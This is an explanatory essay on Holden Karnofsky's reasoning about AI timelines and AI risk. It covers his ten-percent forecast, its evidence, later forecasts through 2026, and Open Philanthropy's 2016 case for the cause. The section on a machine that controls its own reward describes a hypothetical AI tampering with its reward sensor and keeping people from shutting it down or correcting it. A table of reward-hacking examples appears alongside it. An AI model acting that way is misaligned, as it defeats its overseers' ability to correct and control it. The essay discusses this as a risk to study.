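Karnofsky expected readers to ask whether his friends had changed his mind, and wrote that his social circle was a factor but "a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and knew many more people in the effective altruism movement than Karnofsky did. His other housemates sympathised with the movement but weren't closely involved in it. He saw few other effective altruists socially, but many of his colleagues belonged to the movement.

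His early history counts against a purely social explanation. When he criticized MIRI on its supporters' website, he had known and liked some of these people for five years, and had tried not to let that sway him. But he got to know the movement better during the same years that he changed his mind about AI, so it is hard for anyone, including him, to tell how much those relationships influenced the change.

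A bigger problem is that he may have counted some evidence twice. He trusted effective altruists more because they had spotted AI risk early, and that trust made him take AI risk more seriously. He wrote that his changes of mind had partly driven one another. Trusting the movement more for this reason would be reasonable if other evidence had already shown that AI was dangerous. But he admitted that the cause's importance was "far from a settled case", so it was too early to give the movement much credit for being right.

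### Eight years

Karnofsky didn't think he could easily have changed his mind sooner. He had discussed the arguments at length with the people who made them, understood their basic logic, and asked himself whether he was just being stubborn or avoiding low-status company. As he remembered it, he changed his mind gradually because of new evidence, not because he suddenly noticed an error in his logic. He acknowledged that other people had known more and had reasonably disagreed with him, and he still sympathised with people who held his old view. He wrote that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones, or more so.

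Karnofsky had good reason not to give money sooner. GiveWell was looking for proven charities until 2011, and MIRI was badly run until about then. Even in 2014, MIRI took in only about $1.2 million, so a large donor had few places to give.

Karnofsky was too slow to check his assumption about the experts. It concerned what a fairly small group of people thought, and he could have asked them. He made the assumption in 2007 and relied on it in his 2012 critique, but GiveWell's first published interview with a senior computer scientist for the AI investigation took place on 19 February 2014.

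## What supported the claim of at least a ten percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and how has it held up?

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He wrote that without this view, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority.

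### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky thought a funder should compare a possible development with the most significant ones in history. He considered those to be the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so his first, rough definition of transformative AI was AI that brings about a change at least as large.

He then gave a more detailed definition, which he used for his forecast. AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

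- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, if people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that could do, without human help and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages.
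- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The descriptions involving scientists and AI-centred technology are hard to apply in advance, because somebody has to judge what caused a historic change. The one about jobs depends only on what AI can do, so AI could fit it before any employer replaced anyone. Karnofsky admitted that the detailed definition was "far from precise" and that AI might meet either the rough definition or the detailed one without meeting the other. But he thought anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too.

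Karnofsky wanted a broader term than the existing ones. He quoted a definition of artificial general intelligence as AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. Bostrom's *superintelligence* would greatly exceed humans in virtually every domain. *High-level machine intelligence*, the term used in a survey Karnofsky relied on, could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. All of these would probably count as transformative, except, as he explained in a footnote, a machine that cost much more than the people it replaced.

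But a system could also count as transformative with much narrower abilities. It might speed up science enormously by reading papers, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and still be unable to do most jobs.

Karnofsky included cases short of superintelligence for two reasons. Their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence, and they gave AI more ways to become transformative, which affected his estimate of when it would. The broad definition makes a 10 percent probability easier to defend, but it also means the figure is not the chance of the disaster MIRI feared. For example, a huge advance in surveillance could count as transformative without creating a machine that pursued its own goals.

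### What "at least 10 percent" meant

Karnofsky thought the probability of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10 percent, and considered this view "moderately robust". By this he meant that he was "fairly (not highly) confident" that a "maximally thorough investigation" would also produce an estimate of at least 10 percent. He was highly confident that it would produce an estimate of at least 1 percent.

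He was therefore predicting what better-informed people would conclude as well as what AI would do. Suppose someone thinks a full investigation has a 70 percent chance of producing an estimate of 20 percent, and a 30 percent chance of producing an estimate of 3 percent. Their estimate today should be the weighted average, 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 3, or about 15 percent. They can reasonably put the probability above 10 percent while accepting that more research might lower it to 3 percent.

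Karnofsky never gave an upper limit, so his claim also fits a probability of 30 or 60 percent. He thought very high uncertainty was "the only defensible position" on when transformative AI would arrive.

### Surveys and computing power

Karnofsky began with expert surveys and extrapolated trends because he thought readers would expect these to be the best evidence, but he gave them much less weight than his discussions with AI researchers. Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, reviewed both kinds of evidence for Open Philanthropy. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) judged one survey better than the rest, because the others had mostly questioned enthusiasts, people outside AI or groups not chosen by an objective rule. In that survey, which Beckstead had used to argue with Berger in 2014, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most cited AI researchers for the years by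 which high-level machine intelligence would exist, at various levels of probability.

| Probability | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

Both the median and the mean year for a 10 percent probability fell within 20 years of 2016. The means are later than the medians because some respondents gave very late dates. Müller and Bostrom also pressed 17 of the researchers who hadn't replied. Two answered, and both gave earlier dates than the mean and median of the original respondents, which is slight evidence that the original respondents weren't unusually optimistic.

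Karnofsky mainly complained that the researchers had probably answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. People who answer such surveys might also be unusually excited about AI and so expect it too soon. But they might expect it too late if they extrapolated from decades when the field had far less money. Since 2010, companies and investors had started or funded several large AI laboratories, including OpenAI, whose funders had committed $1 billion.

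Muehlhauser added that when people have no idea how long a technology will take, they may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems overconfident. In a collection of published forecasts, the median date had moved later by about one year for every year that passed. His own 70 percent confidence interval for high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years, but he thought he might say 15 to 90 if he forgot this answer and somebody asked again.

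Extrapolating computing power was even less helpful. Forecasters estimated how much computation a human brain does and when a computer of that power would be affordable. One method implied that such a computer was already affordable, at about $3 an hour. Under another set of assumptions, a computer could compete with a person earning $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055.

Muehlhauser put very little weight on any of these dates, because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be a harder problem than hardware. He noted that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and helped others build a home. The dates roughly agreed with the survey, but this was weak support for them, because many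 AI researchers already knew the best-known computing forecasts and may have based their answers on them.

### A few general breakthroughs

Karnofsky put more weight on recent progress in deep learning. Dewey listed results that had impressed or surprised academic researchers, and left out famous ones that hadn't, such as Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!*

In an annual test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, while a trained person got 5.1 percent wrong. The error rate in speech recognition fell from about 24 percent to 8 percent between 2011 and 2015 on a standard set of telephone conversations. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Another system reached roughly human performance on many Atari video games, although its designers hadn't tuned it for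 each game.

Karnofsky qualified some of these results in his footnotes. The image programs did badly on pictures very different from those in the test, so their scores didn't show that computers could see as well as people. The Atari researchers had trained a separate copy of their system on each game. A single copy that could play them all would have been much more impressive.

The range of these successes mattered more to Karnofsky than any one of them. Many people he talked to assumed that each human ability, such as reading papers or designing experiments, would need its own specialised method. Others thought the brain might reuse a few basic methods, in which case a handful of discoveries could bring progress on almost everything at once. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view. Most earlier progress in AI had come from specialised methods, but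 deep learning now worked for images, speech, translation and games.

He considered it a "live possibility" that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI. This meant only that he couldn't rule it out, so he relied on a small group of researchers to arrive at a probability.

### The core open problems

For several months, Karnofsky's friends and technical advisors Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah had been listing what they called the "core open problems" of AI. These were types of reasoning that seemed important and that people could do, but that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. The three also discussed research that might lead to solutions. Open Philanthropy held a meeting at its offices with them and three other early-career researchers, and all six then worked on the list together.

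The group hadn't published its list of problems when Karnofsky wrote his post, and he described only his general impressions. He thought the list was not clearly very long, though the group might have missed some problems. Several of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and improvements to deep learning might solve many of them. In his view, none clearly needed decades of trial and error, a large number of major breakthroughs or more study of the human brain. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps that would involve slow experiments and regulatory approval.

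The group did see possible obstacles. One of the few Karnofsky named was *unsupervised learning*, in which a program learns from data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. He thought it might prove hard enough to slow the whole field dramatically. It later became a main route to progress, as language models learned mostly in this way, by predicting the next piece of ordinary text.

Karnofsky wrote that the six researchers' views, taken together, would "point to" a probability of 10 percent or more within 20 years. He didn't publish their individual estimates or explain how he combined them. This exercise, more than the surveys, persuaded him that the chance was considerable.

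The exercise was a sensible way to look for obstacles, since people who build these systems are more likely than outsiders to know the systems' limits. But a short list of known problems is weak evidence that few problems remain. Researchers often discover the next difficulty only after they solve the current one, and six young researchers who were all excited about deep learning might overlook the same things. Karnofsky had hoped to involve leading researchers from several fields, but he expected this to take years, if they agreed at all.

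### Past false alarms

Karnofsky sometimes heard the argument that he should heavily discount AI researchers' forecasts because researchers had been wrong before. Muehlhauser therefore read histories of the field and tracked down the original predictions. He found in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that exaggeration was worst from 1956 to 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would cause an explosive advance in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" to arrive later, in about 1994, give or take ten years.

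Some of the best-known examples were weaker evidence of overoptimism than they looked. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky strongly denied having said it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". In the earliest expert survey, from 1972, 27 percent of the computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

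After about 1973, few experts suggested they might soon achieve human-level AI, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Karnofsky concluded that there had been one clear false alarm, which gave him little reason to discount researchers' views more than their natural enthusiasm for their field already warranted.

His reading of the history was fair, but a sceptic could point out that researchers had been wrong the last time they were widely optimistic about human-level AI, and that their caution over the next 40 years didn't make their renewed optimism more reliable. Karnofsky himself thought there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed the early forecasts. Muehlhauser suspected that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most substantial critic of the time, would have persuaded him, but he couldn't be sure.

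Karnofsky also considered the objection that predicting such an extreme development requires very strong evidence. He partly agreed, but noted that two comparable transitions had occurred in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. Two transitions in 10,000 years implies a chance of about 0.4 percent in any 20-year period, and one in 300 years implies about 7 percent. He argued that each transition had sped up innovation and so made another more likely, which favours the higher figure. But these figures cover transitions of every kind, so the case for at least 10 percent from AI alone still had to come from evidence about AI.

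He briefly compared AI with other developments that could change the world as much, such as very cheap clean energy, far better control of human biology and radically improved manufacturing. He didn't think most of them were much more likely than transformative AI to happen within 20 years, though pandemics were the main exception. He thought fast progress in AI could speed up nearly all of them.

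### What outsiders could check

Karnofsky warned readers that he did not expect to convince them, because he had based his view on "a large number of undocumented conversations". He laid out the argument and explained which parts an outsider could verify.

| Evidence | Weight in Karnofsky's estimate | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Small | Yes |
| Estimates of brain-scale computing | Small | Yes |
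| Recent progress in deep learning | Considerable | Partly; judging its importance took technical knowledge |
| The idea that a few breakthroughs might be enough | Considerable | Only by consulting experts, who he thought would agree it was possible |
| Core open problems | Largest | No |
| History of past forecasts | Used mainly to answer an objection | Yes; Muehlhauser published his sources |

The evidence that readers could check most easily therefore supported the conclusion least, and Karnofsky said that the surveys and trends alone would not have justified it. He told readers he could think of no way to judge the core open problems except to become an expert or build trusting relationships with experts. He deserves credit for saying so plainly, but it was uncomfortable for an organisation that had put "open" in its name to rely on an estimate that readers had to take on trust.

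Karnofsky and his colleagues had also discussed their conclusions with a significant number of other AI researchers, in confidence and often in a hurry, and "saw few signs that our take is clearly unreasonable". This is a low standard, since a researcher could think 10 percent was much too high without finding it clearly unreasonable, and might not want to spend a short conversation arguing about it.

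### Why 10 percent?

Karnofsky's published writing doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10 percent rather than 5 or 20. It is a round number, and respondents to the survey he relied on had estimated the year in which the probability would reach 10 percent. His advisors' views supported a probability of 10 percent "or greater", but readers couldn't tell whether their estimates were well above 10 percent or just over it.

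He wrote that none of his evidence seemed to support a figure below 10 percent, and that he could identify "no solid justification" for one. A sceptic could answer that he had none for a figure above 10 percent either, since he had also written that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the probability at all. When the evidence is that thin, the estimate depends heavily on whether a person starts from the historical rate of great transitions, which gives a figure below 10 percent, or from the survey, which gives one of at least 10 percent.

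Karnofsky listed findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of core problems, more pessimistic advisors, or surveys predicting much later dates. He also gave a 5 percent chance or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a cancer drug that worked extremely well against many kinds of cancer. These comparisons show that he didn't give every exciting technology a 10 percent chance, but they don't show that he could reliably distinguish a 10 percent chance from a 5 percent one.

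It isn't clear how much the exact figure mattered. He never said what probability would have been too low for AI to become a major priority, and a 5 percent chance of a change as great as the industrial revolution would still have been very important.

### Later estimates by Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy's staff later did some of the investigation that Karnofsky had wished for. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model as large as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody would be able to afford it. She put the chance of transformative AI at roughly 15 percent by 2036 and 50 percent by about 2050, as she recalled two years later (Cotra, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). Her definition was more economic than Karnofsky's: software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, according to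 a 2021 interview with her (AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, ignored the details of AI technology and asked what a person should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet succeeded. In his simplest model, the first year of research has a 1 in k chance of success. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is:

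m / (k + n + m − 1)

The standard rule for someone who knows nothing sets k at 2, which gives a 20 percent chance for the 16 years to 2036. It also gives AI's founders an even chance of success in their first year, which Davidson thought absurd. He found a k of 300 more reasonable, and that gives 4 percent. After allowing for the rapid growth in the number of researchers and in the computing power they used, he arrived at 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent. He was forecasting a machine that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money, which is a harder goal than transformative AI.

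Karnofsky had claimed his estimate was robust and predicted what further investigation would find, so these studies are the closest thing to a test of that claim. Cotra's figure was above 10 percent. Davidson's was slightly below it, though he considered a harder goal and deliberately left out much of the evidence. Both were well above 1 percent. Karnofsky drew on these and other studies when he restated his view in *AI Timelines* in about 2021. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

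Neither study was fully independent of the original claim, since both Cotra and Davidson worked for Open Philanthropy, though the organisation had outside academics review them. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the EA Forum, counted six Open Philanthropy analyses among the nine pieces in Karnofsky's summary of the evidence. Karnofsky acknowledged that no active, robust expert consensus supported the 10 percent claim, but he thought the claim did not contradict any such consensus.

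In 2022, Cotra raised her estimate for 2036 to about 35 percent and moved her median date earlier, to about 2040. The main change over the decade was therefore that a forecast many people had considered too high began to look too low. Yudkowsky had thought it too low for some time. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argued that Open Philanthropy had really acted on the view that AI was probably more than 30 years away, and he invited people to show him contrary evidence. That view is compatible with the ten percent claim, since a person who sees a 10 percent chance within 20 years may still think the most likely date is much later. Cotra's own median in 2020 was 30 years away.

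### The position in late 2026

AI has not clearly fit any of Karnofsky's three descriptions of transformative AI, but it has come much closer to some of them, and nearly ten years of his twenty-year window remain.

AI has advanced furthest in research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), from The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

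Karnofsky's description requires AI that can do all of a scientist's work without help. OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI also hasn't yet developed a technology comparable to the steam engine.

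Jobs are harder to judge, because nobody has measured what share of the tasks people did in 2016 a machine could now do alone and at the same cost. METR tracks how long a skilled person would need for the software and similar tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Even so, an employee who failed at half of their assignments would still need a lot of supervision. Many jobs are also physical. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, checked experts' predictions from a 2016 survey and judged that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts expected and robotics more slowly (AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*).

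Economic data suggest that AI hasn't replaced workers on anything like the necessary scale. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, though employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Economists at MIT and elsewhere found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Low adoption doesn't settle the matter, because Karnofsky's description is about what AI can do, not how many people use it. But employers would have strong reasons to adopt machines that could do most jobs alone for the same money.

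AI-centred technologies have become dangerous without transforming civilisation. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the "critical" level for cyberattack abilities on OpenAI's own scale. Such systems could do great damage, but Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI was a permanent change in how people live.

### Forecasts for the rest of the window

Forecasters still disagree by decades about AI timelines. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. People with a strong record in forecasting tournaments gave a median of 2047.

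Even these slow forecasts fit Karnofsky's claim. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Spreading that evenly over the years until then gives about 16 percent by May 2036, for a goal that is stricter than transformative AI in most ways. The forecaster might put less of the chance in the early years, but would have to shift a lot of it to later ones to get below 10 percent. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

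Other people expect much faster change. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies benefit if people believe their products will soon become far more powerful. The AI Futures group, which makes independent forecasts, wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its expected dates had moved slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

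But forecasts have moved in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, roughly halved their estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated within three years. Ord, who had argued with Karnofsky about priors in 2011, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. A forecast of 10 percent or more by 2036 no longer seems bold, but whatever consensus there is on this depends on progress made since 2016.

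### What the outcome can show

The window closes in May 2036, and even a clear result will be limited evidence of whether 10 percent was the right number. Suppose an observer considers 10 percent and 1 percent equally likely to have been the true probability in 2016. If transformative AI arrives in time, Bayes's rule raises their confidence in the higher figure to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 percent. If it doesn't, their confidence falls only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 percent. Its arrival would therefore be strong evidence against people who had thought it almost impossible, but a missed deadline would hardly count against Karnofsky, who could say he had never expected transformative AI by then.

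If transformative AI did arrive within the twenty years, that wouldn't show that Karnofsky had been well calibrated either. An observer choosing between 10 percent and 50 percent should then favour 50 percent by five to one, and might conclude that he had been too cautious. Testing whether someone's 10 percent forecasts are accurate requires many of them, about a tenth of which should come true. Karnofsky made only one forecast of this kind, and its parts aren't independent enough to count separately.

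People may not even agree on whether transformative AI arrived within the twenty years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from old forecasts, partly because they were often too vague to score. Karnofsky's detailed definition is better than most, but it still uses vague phrases such as "widely credited". One commenter discussing *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum essay, expected people to disagree for years about whether AI could take over from humanity, as they already do about whether it has reached human-level generality.

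Karnofsky's reasons are easier to test than his probability estimate. He thought a few general methods might work across many kinds of intellectual task, although many people he spoke to expected each to need a separate solution. Since then, developers have used closely related deep learning methods to build systems that write, program, translate and prove theorems. This is good evidence for his hypothesis, and it came well before the forecast period ends in 2036.

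## What was the published case for making AI risk a top priority?

The ten percent forecast was only the first step in the case that Karnofsky published in May 2016. A reader could accept it and still think that transformative AI would be safe, that other people would deal with any danger, or that it was too early to do anything useful. Karnofsky didn't write his post as a formal argument, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

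1. There is at least a 10 percent chance that someone will develop transformative AI within 20 years.
2. Misuse of transformative AI, or a serious accident with it, could cause a global catastrophe.
3. Few people are working to prevent this, and few donors are paying them to.
4. Some useful work can start now, before anyone knows how transformative AI will be built.
5. Open Philanthropy can support this work without doing more harm than good.
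6. Its senior staff will do more good by spending time on this than on causes with grants ready to make.
7. Open Philanthropy should therefore make AI risk a major priority.

Karnofsky called much of his reasoning "highly debatable". He had long seen the cause as important and neglected, and his biggest reservation had been tractability.

### Importance

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, whether or not transformative AI arrived soon. He thought it could speed up medical diagnosis, prevent traffic accidents and improve translation, among many other things. He also expected that if transformative AI was getting close, many people would see both its benefits and its dangers and work toward a good outcome.

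His case rested on the gap between AI's best and worst possible outcomes. He could think of no other development that was as likely within 20 years, would change the world as much, and could turn out either so well or so badly. If AI had only a one in ten chance of mattering in that time, its stakes had to be more than ten times those of an ordinary cause to make up for the low odds. He thought they were easily that much higher than the stakes of any U.S. policy cause Open Philanthropy had considered.

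He worried about misuse because AI might help someone develop another enormously powerful technology and do permanent damage with it. But he didn't want misuse to dominate people's thinking about AI or other powerful technologies.

Accidents were harder to explain. Programmers might give a system a goal that differed from the one they intended, or the system might fail to detect that its circumstances had changed. People might not catch the problem in time, because a harmful strategy can look like a clever one. Companies racing to release their systems might also skip precautions.

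Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, since he expected people to take steps to prevent it. He also thought that only some kinds of transformative AI could cause one. He gave no probability and wrote that he could imagine changing his mind significantly within a year or so.

He gave job losses and inequality lower priority, but saw some value in preparing for them, and for driverless cars, better surveillance and robots in war. He thought most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI.

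### A machine that controls its own reward

Karnofsky used a problem with reinforcement learning to show non-technical readers what an accident might involve. DeepMind's Atari program received the game's score as its reward and learned to choose moves that raised it. The program could only play the game, so it had to play better to get a higher score. A more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could alter the sensor that reported its reward. It could then set the sensor to the maximum and try to stop anyone from switching the system off or changing the sensor back.

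This would be a correct solution to the problem its designers had written down, even though it wasn't what they wanted. Imagine a robot that earns up to 10 points an hour from a sensor that measures how clean an office is. Honest cleaning earns 7 points an hour. Tampering with the sensor takes three hours, during which the robot earns nothing, but afterwards it gets 10 points an hour without cleaning. Over T hours, the two strategies earn:

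cleaning = 7T

tampering = 10 × (T − 3)

In an eight-hour test, cleaning earns 56 points and tampering earns 50, so a robot that maximises its reward cleans the office and seems safe. Over 100 hours, cleaning earns 700 points and tampering earns 970, so the same robot tampers with its sensor. Tampering earns those points only if people leave the sensor alone, so the robot also has a reason to keep people away from it.

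Karnofsky gave a different reason why testing might miss the problem. A system might not discover the strategy until it was quite sophisticated and had a lot of data about the real world. He wanted researchers to design systems that pursued the actual goal rather than a signal they could manipulate, even when they could observe the goal only indirectly.

### Neglectedness

A few organisations were already working on such problems in 2016. MIRI was trying to work out mathematically how an advanced AI should reason and make decisions. Bostrom and his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute studied strategy, and the Future of Life Institute was distributing Musk's money to researchers. Most of these groups had ties to effective altruism, and Karnofsky thought few of their staff had substantial experience in mainstream AI research. He thought some of the groups could use much more money.

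OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, had also promised to work on the risks, and Musk was now giving it his time and significant funding. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size focused on the risks, and he thought government funders were heavily constrained.

He most wanted leading AI researchers to take charge of the technical work, but their field gave them little incentive to do so. He also wanted institutions with policy experience to consider how governments, companies and scientists should respond to different scenarios, and to identify early signs of each. They could start with nearer-term problems, such as the misuse of drones.

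Karnofsky admitted that the well-funded AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves. That summer, MIRI reported in its newsletter that the White House was asking the public for information on "safety and control issues for AI", and that Alphabet's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, had come out in favour of safety research. These were signs of interest, but they didn't fund any research, so Karnofsky was probably right that the work was neglected in 2016, though he had less reason to expect it to stay neglected.

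### Tractability

Karnofsky used to think that AI would change so much before it became transformative that any technical work done at the time would almost certainly be irrelevant. He gave two reasons for dropping this view. His forecast was one, because methods would have less time to change if transformative AI came within 20 years. He had also talked to more people about the technical problems and now thought there was plenty worth doing, however long transformative AI took.

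His list included the kinds of research that Amodei and Steinhardt had suggested in 2015, on learning what people value and on making AI more reliable and easier to understand. It also included designing learning systems that would not take control of their own rewards or have unreasonably far-reaching effects, mathematical methods for checking that a system meets its specification, and better theory about which properties a powerful AI should have. He also listed an approach that the researcher Paul Christiano had set out in a series of blog posts.

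In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gave a fuller account of such problems. It defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
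| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because it can't ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The problems are harder than they look. To prevent side effects, designers could penalise the robot for any change to the room, but then it would also try to stop people from changing anything. They could instead penalise it only for differences from how the room would have looked if it had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example if the robot is holding a heavy box.

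Amodei and his co-authors also considered penalising a robot for its *empowerment*, which is roughly how much information its actions can carry about what happens next. A robot that can only press a button or leave it alone has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes, so the measure doesn't reflect how much damage the robot could do. Researchers could study such problems without waiting for transformative AI, which supports Karnofsky's claim that there was work to do.

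*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is weaker evidence that experts agreed with Karnofsky about catastrophes, because a researcher could welcome the paper without expecting AI ever to threaten civilisation. The paper says that nobody has to "invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" in Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Karnofsky (2016), in a post with the same title as the paper, recommended it as a guide to the cause's tractability and disclosed that four of its six authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy.

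Karnofsky also thought that research that turned out to be useless could still help, by getting more people with technical training to think about the risks so that they would be ready when the problems became clearer. He thought philanthropists were especially good at giving a young field steady support for many years, which Open Philanthropy was already doing in immigration and macroeconomic policy. Building a field is a reasonable aim, but it makes the case for funding hard to disprove, because a donor can always describe failed research as an investment in researchers. Karnofsky partly guarded against this by adding that the field would grow best if people were doing good and plausibly useful work.

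He was more hesitant about policy. He thought government regulation of AI would probably do harm at that stage by slowing useful technology or driving research underground or abroad. People whom Open Philanthropy paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which might encourage such regulation. He was interested in funding credible public analysis of whether governments should act, even if the answer was that they shouldn't for the foreseeable future.

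### The 25 conversations

In the months before he published the post, Karnofsky and his colleagues approached AI researchers they didn't already know well, looking especially for sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies, and the rest with students and junior researchers.

Karnofsky and his colleagues found fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Only a couple of the people they spoke to were highly sceptical, although a few prominent researchers who might have shared that view declined to talk. Most of the people they interviewed hadn't spent much time on the subject. Those who had views generally seemed to support Open Philanthropy's goals, though not everything in the post. The conversations made the team slightly more optimistic about the cause.

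The sample was small and wasn't random. Even if the 25 researchers had been chosen at random, finding two strong sceptics among them would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 26 percent for the share of strong sceptics in the whole field. If the ten people who hadn't talked were all strong sceptics too, the share among those approached would be 12 out of 35, or 34 percent. Looking for sceptics should have raised their number, while the refusals probably lowered it. The researchers also had a reason to be polite, because they were talking to someone who might fund work in their field.

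A larger survey the same year gave similar results. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, two thirds of the machine learning researchers who responded thought the risk Russell had described was at least a moderately important problem, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a paper on the survey, warned that people with strong views may be more likely to respond. It also found that forecasts differed widely by region, with Asian respondents predicting machines that could outperform people at every task in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

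The 25 conversations are good evidence that Open Philanthropy could work with AI researchers without meeting general hostility. They are weak evidence about how dangerous AI was, because most of the people involved had hardly thought about the danger.

### Plans, principles and reservations

Open Philanthropy was already looking into the few grants that were ready to be made and studying how earlier philanthropists had helped technical fields grow. It hoped to later fund academic centres, workshops, individual researchers, and fellowships for people who wanted to learn about both AI and its risks.

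Karnofsky set out several principles for this work. He and his colleagues would keep the benefits of AI in mind, concentrate on the dangers with the highest stakes, and prefer projects useful in many possible futures. They would seek a lot of advice before making major grants and rely on technical experts to judge technical work. Open Philanthropy had joined the Future of Life Institute's grant programme in 2015 only because an expert panel, not its own non-technical staff, would choose the winners.

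He took the possibility of doing harm seriously. He believed efforts to publicise AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. Funding the wrong research without the support of leading scientists could also damage the reputation of safety work. He thought Open Philanthropy was well placed to avoid these mistakes because it knew both AI researchers and the people most worried about the risks.

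Karnofsky listed other reservations in the post. His forecast might be wrong, and he and his colleagues might be working in an "echo chamber". Planning for such a distant and poorly understood danger might be futile. Catastrophic accidents might also prove fairly easy to prevent, in which case the early work would look like a waste.

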